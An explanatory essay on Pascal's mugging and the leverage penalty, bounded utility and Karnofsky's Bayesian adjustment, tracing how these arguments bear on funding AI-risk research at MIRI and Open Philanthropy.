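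Mennen replied that a person who has imagined the evidence has already done the thinking. Suppose they put the chance of ever seeing the sky open like this at 10⁻¹², and the chance that the mugger would then be honest at 1 in 1,000. Before the sky opens, they must already give the mugger's honesty a probability of at least 10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵. At that probability, paying five dollars for the offer of a googolplex lives is overwhelmingly worthwhile. This is a strong objection, because limited computing power can excuse someone who has never considered the scene, but the post describes it in detail.

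### Adding a complexity penalty

A leverage penalty alone leaves the mugger's offer too attractive. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a customer haggling with the mugger, who agrees to save N/500 lives for a penny. Under the penalty, this smaller claim has a probability of 500/N, so the customer still saves one life on average, now for a penny.

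The sum of all such possibilities is also infinite. A 1/N chance of saving N lives contributes one life to the expected value, as does a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on without end. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by a complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes b bits to describe and offers N lives then contributes

2⁻ᵇ × (1/N) × N = 2⁻ᵇ lives

In the standard encoding of programs, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most 1. The whole sum is therefore finite.

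A commenter suggested that the leverage penalty might be unnecessary, because probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't stay above 1/N for every large N. Another replied that a complexity prior can still give a simple number such as 3↑↑↑3 far more probability than its neighbours, and that a mugger would use such numbers.

The complexity penalty also lowers the offer's value after the sky opens. With evidence of strength L and a penalty of b bits, the offer is worth L/2ᵇ lives, so the figure of a billion lives holds only if the penalty is zero. At 30 bits the offer is worth about one life. At 332 bits, the length Yudkowsky thought plausible for the Matrix Lord story, it is worth about 10⁻⁹¹ lives, and the person should keep the five dollars unless the evidence is much stronger than a billion to one.

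Yudkowsky asked whether both penalties could describe a single reality. He imagined a multiverse containing every possible program, in which each universe gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" that depends on its simplicity and divides it among everything inside. A person in a universe of 3↑↑↑3 parts would get only a tiny share. He chose the silly name to mark his confusion. A commenter with a background in physics objected that nobody can test such a theory, so it can't tell us how to build an AI. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't endorsing the multiverse, only using it to show that the penalties don't contradict each other.

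Hanson wrote in the comments that Yudkowsky had understood his suggestion. Hanson also expected people to find scenarios that upset it. Yudkowsky called the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards". He first described the problem as "semi-open", then changed this to "wide-open" after a commenter pointed out that even a correct solution would need much better arguments before anyone could trust an AI with it.

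### Three rules and one offer

EEV, Karnofsky's adjustment and the leverage penalty differ most clearly when a stranger makes the same unsupported offer at different sizes. In the table, the EEV user gives every offer a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. Karnofsky's column uses X/(X² + 1), with one life as the unit of value. The leverage columns leave out the complexity penalty, which would divide their values by 2ᵇ for very large offers.

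| Lives offered | EEV | Karnofsky's example | Leverage penalty, no evidence | Leverage penalty, evidence of 10⁹ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | 1 | about 999,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁹ |
| a googolplex | a googolplex ÷ 10,000 | 1 ÷ a googolplex | 1 | about 10⁹ |

Naming a larger number helps the mugger under EEV. It hurts him under Karnofsky's rule and makes no difference under the leverage penalty, so he has to produce evidence instead.

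Karnofsky's rule resists unsupported claims most strongly, but his normal prior may be too resistant when the evidence is good. His formula takes a very precise estimate almost literally, but only because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes a huge error practically impossible. Real observations can always be badly wrong because of fraud, a misplaced decimal point or a hallucination. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is one in a billion however careful the measurement, and that these mistakes typically produce readings above 10. The prior probability of a true value above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so a reading above 10 is more than 100 trillion times as likely to come from a mistake as from a true value that high.

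With those figures, the person can't come to believe in any value more than about 6 standard deviations above average, because the prior probability of such a value is also about one in a billion. Under a log-normal prior whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the limit is e⁶, or about 400 times the typical action. Under a heavy-tailed prior in which the probability of exceeding X is X^(−1.5), the limit is a million. Independent checks can raise all these limits, but checks that could all fail for the same reason, such as the observer being deceived or dreaming, can't.

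So a person with Karnofsky's normal prior becomes a Muggle, and in one respect a worse one than Yudkowsky's. The normal distribution's tail falls so much faster than 1/X that even seeing the mugger open the sky would not make the offer to save a googolplex lives worth five dollars. Karnofsky's example of a random whole number doesn't help here, because many different mistakes can produce a very high estimate.

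In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas proposes a way to test whether anyone really holds such a prior. He imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity could prevent an astronomical loss of future value, and behaves like a fair coin if not. Someone with a prior of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ would need to see about 77 heads in a row before thinking it more likely than not that humanity could prevent the loss. Kaas expects that most people would begin to change their minds after a few dozen. He also doubts that it would take log(3↑↑↑3) heads to convince anyone that a mugger was honest, which counts against the leverage penalty as a description of what people believe.

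### Objections to the leverage penalty

One commenter suggested that bystanders might be able to believe the mugger, since they hear the offer but have no influence over it, and asked whether the probability would suddenly fall by a factor of 3↑↑↑3 if one of them stepped forward to help. Another commenter answered that the penalty should apply to the location. The mugger is himself one person among 3↑↑↑3, so a bystander is just as unlikely to be standing next to someone with that much power. On this view, everyone in the street should give his story the same probability, regardless of who has the five dollars.

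A mugger can also promise the whole benefit to one person, for example 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness. A penalty based on the number of people affected gives no reason to doubt him, but one based on causes and effects does, because a life that long contains an immense number of moments and very few of them can decide all the rest. By the same reasoning, anyone at the start of a very long life would have to find it astonishing to be there so early. Yudkowsky had worried that his proposal might have strange consequences of this kind for anthropic reasoning, which deals with what people can infer from their own place in the universe.

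In another commenter's version, a Matrix Lord runs human history over and over. In each run, he offers a few people the chance to spare one person a speck of dust in the eye in each of the next googolplex runs. Vast influence is then common, so the penalty seems not to apply. But later runs would contain a speck for each of a vast number of earlier refusals, far more than could fit into ordinary lives. If there is a limit to how much any one life can gain or lose, the average person's total influence is limited too, and Hanson's argument still works.

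Hanson's count supports the penalty with an argument about how common influence is, so avoiding the mugger isn't the only reason for it. If it were, Kaas's objection to choosing a prior for its convenient results, which a commenter also made to Yudkowsky, would be decisive. But Hanson's argument depends on a particular view of anthropic reasoning. Kaas points out that if someone is unsure of that view, and treats the doubt as an ordinary probability, the mugging returns. Suppose they are 99 percent sure that the penalty is right, and that without it the Matrix Lord story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The remaining 1 percent gives the story a probability of 10⁻¹⁰², and a googolplex lives easily outweigh that. Yudkowsky could avoid this only by never doubting the penalty, which is hard to combine with being ready to rethink his priors when the sky opens.

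Mennen's 2017 post tried to avoid the penalty by imagining N copies of you. A Matrix Lord will approach exactly one copy and kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. You are choosing a policy for all the copies, so the argument doesn't depend on the coincidence of being the one he approaches. Critics answered that equally large worlds with no Matrix Lords are far more probable. If ordinary con men approach one copy in 10 billion, a policy of paying costs N/10¹⁰ copies five dollars each, and that total loss outweighs the tiny chance of saving N lives.

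Mennen accepted this in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, but replied with a still larger world of N² copies, where N of them meet real Matrix Lords who each control N others. The critics can answer with a world of N² copies and only con men, Mennen can answer that with N³ copies, and so on. The verdict on whether to pay switches each time, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, so someone who values every extra life equally has no reason either to pay or to refuse. The sum would converge if reality came in shares with a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's multiverse, but Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that reality works this way.

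### Policies and bounded utility

Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, also replied in December 2017. He would refuse at first and pay once the sky opened, because of how his policy affects other people. He argues that robbers carry guns because people give money to armed robbers, and that paying for unsupported promises would likewise encourage more of them. After the display in the sky, the mugger has plainly spent more than five dollars' worth of effort and has little to gain from lying. This is good practical advice, but a commenter replied that without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of 3↑↑↑3 lives outweighs any number of ordinary frauds. Kaas adds that one can change the story so that the policy affects no one else.

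Mennen's own solution is a bounded utility function. With unbounded utility, any probability above zero is worth five dollars if the prize is large enough. Someone who would refuse to pay no matter how large the prize was therefore has bounded utility, whatever they say about their priors. Mennen reads Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 chance as a sign of bounded utility. He also gives an example without tiny probabilities, in which humanity chooses between a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² lives and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times as many expected lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would refuse it.

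*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) examines the drawbacks of a bound. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks sensible. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10²¹ tries, and dies that night.

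The paper shows that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three defects. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good above any certain good. A timid theory sometimes ranks avoiding a tiny extra risk above an arbitrarily large gain. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Maximising expected value with a bound on value is a timid theory.

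Timidity can make decisions depend on distant events that nobody can influence. Under the earlier function 1 − 1/n², ten happy people for certain were better than a 90 percent chance of a trillion. If a trillion happy people already live in a remote galaxy, the gamble becomes better, because ten more people add almost nothing. Mennen doesn't find all such dependence irrational. If Alice and Bob are both in danger and a copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet, he thinks the copy's safety is a reason to save Bob.

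The leverage penalty does not escape this trilemma. The devil's stated odds are true in the story, so a person who values every extra year equally would still make all 50,000 trades. The penalty only makes it hard to believe that anyone is really offering such tickets. Bounded utility would prevent the trades, but it may not if the person doubts that utility is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility must act recklessly if they give a reckless theory any credence at all.

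## What each argument implies for funding AI-risk work

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky argues that a leverage penalty does not rule out work on existential risk. Anyone who helps humanity survive affects every later generation, so the penalty makes the prior probability of having such influence very low. He finds that ordinary experience is enough to overcome that prior.

### The improbability of living on Earth

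The galaxies humanity could reach contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Yudkowsky uses the same number as a rough stand-in for the centuries of life they could support. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and between them they decide whether any of that life comes about. Hanson's count allowed 10 people per event and 10 events per person. With 10¹¹ people per event instead, the prior probability of being one of them is

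(10¹¹ × 10) ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, because 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸. Yudkowsky thinks looking around a room supplies far more, because hardly anyone in a vast future civilisation would see what people on Earth see. Chance hallucinations of life on Earth would outnumber real experiences of it among a googolplex of lives, but not among 10⁸⁰.

Being an important donor adds little to the improbability. If 10⁴ people make a major contribution to the project that saves the galaxies, being one of them is 10⁷ times less likely than being human, which adds about 23 bits of improbability. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who finds this too improbable should have even more trouble believing that they live on Earth. He also rejects the idea that donors should assume they are among the many deluded people who think they are important. Someone who reasoned this way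 would suspect that every further argument was another delusion, and would become a Muggle because of a prior of only one in a million.

This argument answers one objection to AI-risk work, but it doesn't show that the work is any good. A donor who sees a charity's donation page has strong evidence that they are giving to a charity, but the page is no evidence that this charity will be the one that saves the galaxies.

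Yudkowsky warns that applying his post to real charities is "probably a bad idea". He thinks people living just before superhuman AI arrives should expect plenty of medium-probability chances to influence the future, so they don't need to argue from tiny ones. In a 2013 comment he added that medium-probability projects would beat low-probability ones whenever the two competed for the same money.

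### A doomsday argument from importance

In his calculation, Yudkowsky assumes a huge future and asks whether someone can believe they live near its beginning. In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks whether living at such an important moment is evidence that the huge future will never happen.

Mogensen starts from the view that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference they could make to the value of human history. Suppose that 10 billion people live through this period and that nobody else is as important. If humanity dies out after 100 billion people have lived, one person in 10 is this important. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, one in 10,000 is. Being this important is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity dies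 out. Someone who was 95 percent confident of survival, or odds of 19 to 1, would drop to odds of 19 to 1,000, or just under 2 percent, after taking their own importance into account.

The older doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to a person's place in the order of births, and few people accept it. A common reply is that a world with more people in it was more likely to include you, which cancels the shift. Mogensen thinks this reply can cancel only one shift, and that it is already needed to cancel the one from knowing "I am here now". He thinks learning your importance adds something to that knowledge, while learning your birth order does not. That step is open to doubt, because if "here" means a particular place in history, the place already determines how important its occupant is. If "here" could mean any place, knowing that you are "here" seems to reveal nothing about the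 size of the population.

Mogensen thinks one could avoid the gloomy conclusion by believing that people today have almost no influence over the long-run future. He leans towards this belief but does not know whether reducing extinction risk would then still deserve priority.

The gloomy conclusion weakens the case for funding less than the escape from it does. With Mogensen's figures, confidence in survival falls in proportion to the size of the future, so the future contributes about 1.9 trillion expected lives however many people it might contain. Size cancels out in the same way under the leverage penalty. The expected total is still more than 200 times the present population. But if nobody can influence the outcome, as the escape implies, a grant achieves nothing.

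### How likely the estimate has to be

Donors can avoid these puzzles by counting only people who are alive today, as Kaas does in part of *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had estimated in a talk that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar, or roughly one for every 10 cents. Kaas puts the cost of saving a life through international aid at about $1,000. By these figures, AI-risk research saves about 10,000 times as many lives per dollar as aid. If Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that it is right is enough for the research to match aid.

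Asteroid tracking, where the figures are firmer, looks much less cost-effective. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. Protecting 10 billion people from it saves 10,000 lives in expectation. The search cost about $100 million, or $10,000 per life, which is ten times the cost of aid if future generations are not counted.

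Salamon's figure is 100,000 times better than that, and Kaas agrees that such a gap needs explaining. If AI research is such a bargain, other funders should already have taken it up. Kaas suggests that they may have stayed away because the subject sounds absurd, draws on many academic fields and has no expert consensus. Small asteroids also give people a reason to prepare for large ones, but AI has no equivalent smaller disasters. Kaas concedes that all this is also evidence that the problem isn't real.

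Karnofsky replied in a comment on the essay that he agreed with its title and always had. He thought the adjustment defeated only the case for a charity that had no strong argument for its impact and relied on the size of the stakes. He believed many readers thought the stakes alone were enough. Yudkowsky asked who these readers were, since he had coined "Pascal's mugging" to describe a mistake.

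They still disagreed about how much evidence a charity needs. Karnofsky had written elsewhere that few past actions with enormous calculated benefits had worked out, and that he would heavily discount even a claim of a "1% chance of saving the world". Kaas answered that if a project claims a 10 percent chance of success, a few failures of similar projects are only moderate evidence against it. Kaas's point is fair, but a donor can't judge from a break-even figure how likely the estimate is to be right. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is far larger than any in the mugger's story, but someone still has to argue for it.

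### Aid and the distant future

Karnofsky also argued that ordinary aid has long-run effects of its own, because the people it saves go on to help others. Kaas tried to estimate one such effect, faster economic growth. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had estimated that each year's delay in colonising space puts about one of 6.3 billion galaxies out of reach. A year's delay is therefore about as bad as a 1 in 6.3 billion chance of extinction.

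Suppose a poor country of 100 million people brings colonisation forward by a month. Each person then accounts for 1/1,200,000,000 of a year, which is worth as much as averting a 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸ chance of extinction. At $1,000 per life, $1 million of aid saves 1,000 people, which is worth as much as averting a 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵ chance. A $1 million grant for work on extinction risk would do more for the distant future if it averted even a slightly larger chance than that.

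Aid could also make extinction more or less likely by changing how stable the world is or how fast dangerous technologies develop. Kaas had no figure for this effect, but thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safer. In another discussion, Shulman guessed that vaccination might be a billionth as cost-effective as work aimed directly at survival, but probably not 10²⁰ times less cost-effective. If he is right, Karnofsky's point rules out the most astronomical comparisons, but direct work is still far ahead for anyone who values the distant future enough.

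### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

These arguments did not settle whether the Singularity Institute deserved funding. Karnofsky had already written in a 2010 post for GiveWell that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Two years later, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. His main objections were about AI, and they would matter even to a donor who took expected-value estimates literally.

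The Institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit with what humans want, before anyone built a superhuman AI with other goals. Karnofsky put the chance that switching on such a system would lead to disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He thought this because the argument could contain an error or define safety wrongly, and nobody would have tested it by experiment.

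Karnofsky thought "tool" AI would be much safer than "agent" AI. A tool like Google Maps calculates possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide what to do, while an agent would carry out the plan itself. He complained that the Institute assumed advanced AI would have to be an agent and never properly argued for this. He also thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

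Karnofsky expected the Institute's work to increase the risk of extinction, if it affected that risk at all. If he was right, higher stakes are a reason to withhold money. Supporters who thought even a tiny probability of success would justify funding the Institute were assuming its effect would be good.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Yet he considered existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors committed to the cause put their money in a fund for future organisations.

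### What he later funded, and why

Four years later, Karnofsky was helping to fund the same organisation, by then called MIRI. He was now leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called AI risk an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity". He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI would transform society within 20 years at least as much as the industrial revolution had, and he was more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent.

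Karnofsky wrote that he was using "an expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely scenarios with a large potential impact. A 10 percent chance is far larger than the mugger's, so this differs from the reasoning he had attacked in 2011, though it sounds similar. He also gave separate figures for what he believed and what he was surest of, which fits his earlier concern about unreliable estimates. His biggest reservation was whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He hoped that funding would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the problem, even if the early projects failed.

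The grants to MIRI began small. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records $500,000 in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave this grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and said it saw value in MIRI's work but doubted its approach and found the quality of its research hard to judge. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). Good Ventures lists a further $2.65 million over two years from February 2019. Open Philanthropy set the amount of a $7.7 million grant in 2020 by combining the judgements of a committee. It also committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory.

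Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also from 2016. He had once assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that their failure to endorse MIRI meant they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people working in AI and found that most had not thought about the question. Nick Bostrom then made much the same case as MIRI in his book *Superintelligence*. It received a great deal of praise, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem. A conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

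Karnofsky also became less confident in tool AI. None of the researchers whose criticisms he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful behaviour, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers, which undermined his hope that people could inspect a tool's reasoning.

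Besides responding to this new evidence, Karnofsky changed his method. He had believed that projects rarely succeed without feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. But a study of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy found more impressive results without such loops than he expected. He was also struck by how often thinkers such as the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reached correct conclusions through simple arguments. He became more willing to investigate strange ideas, though he still thought it unwise to bet on an argument just because it had no obvious flaws. He also still defended giving to GiveWell's top charities, especially for people with little time to investigate.

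The new evidence seems to explain most of the change in Karnofsky's view of AI, because it bore directly on his reasons for doubt. The new method explains why he would act without the track record he had once demanded. Neither required him to accept that high stakes could make up for a weak argument. Open Philanthropy limited the size of its first MIRI grant because of doubts about the research, which fits this reading.

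Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to EA Crux Project's online profile *Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

### From the risk of catastrophe to the effect of a grant

The danger itself may be far too likely to count as Pascalian. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things will go well if humanity remains as reckless as it is now, and he thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should.

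Anyone who accepts odds like these can't dismiss AI risk as a remote possibility, but the odds don't show what a donation would achieve. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, raised this problem in 2015. If 10⁵² people could live in the future, a $1,000 donation saves 10³⁵ expected lives if it cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, but only 10⁻¹⁴ if it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁶. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which reduction was right.

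In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander (2015) answered that nobody should use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. A newspaper then reports a tied election between Trump and Sanders and the researcher's second lottery win in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, so Matthews's smaller figure would make a successful donation even less likely.

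This is a good argument against inventing tiny probabilities for events. But the value of a donation depends on how much it reduces the risk. That reduction can be close to zero if the donation's good and bad effects nearly cancel, and the donation could even increase the risk, as Karnofsky feared in 2012.

An invented example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and a donor gives $1 million to a research project. For the grant to avert the catastrophe, the project has to produce a usable safety method, developers who would otherwise have had nothing as good have to adopt it, and the method has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

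| | Hopeful figures | Cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe occurs without the grant | 20% | 20% |
| Project produces a usable method | 10% | 1% |
| Developers adopt it and had no equivalent | 5% | 0.5% |
| Method makes the difference | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the grant averts catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected lives saved | 80,000 | 80 |

At $1,000 per life, the same money would save 1,000 people through aid. The grant is 80 times better than aid with the hopeful figures and about 12 times worse with the cautious ones, although the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in both columns. Raising that risk to 100 percent would only multiply the results by five. The other three rows affect the results more, and they are the kind of rough guesses that Karnofsky's adjustment is meant to discount.

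A grant with a small chance of preventing catastrophe can still be part of a field with a reasonable chance of doing so. If the effects added up, 10,000 grants totaling $10 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points with the hopeful figures, but by only 0.01 points with the cautious ones. The hopeful result would meet Yudkowsky's demand for medium probabilities, even though no single donor could expect to make the difference.

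The table also leaves out the chance that the research does harm. If the research had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, for example by helping someone build a dangerous system sooner, the expected benefit in the hopeful column would fall to zero.
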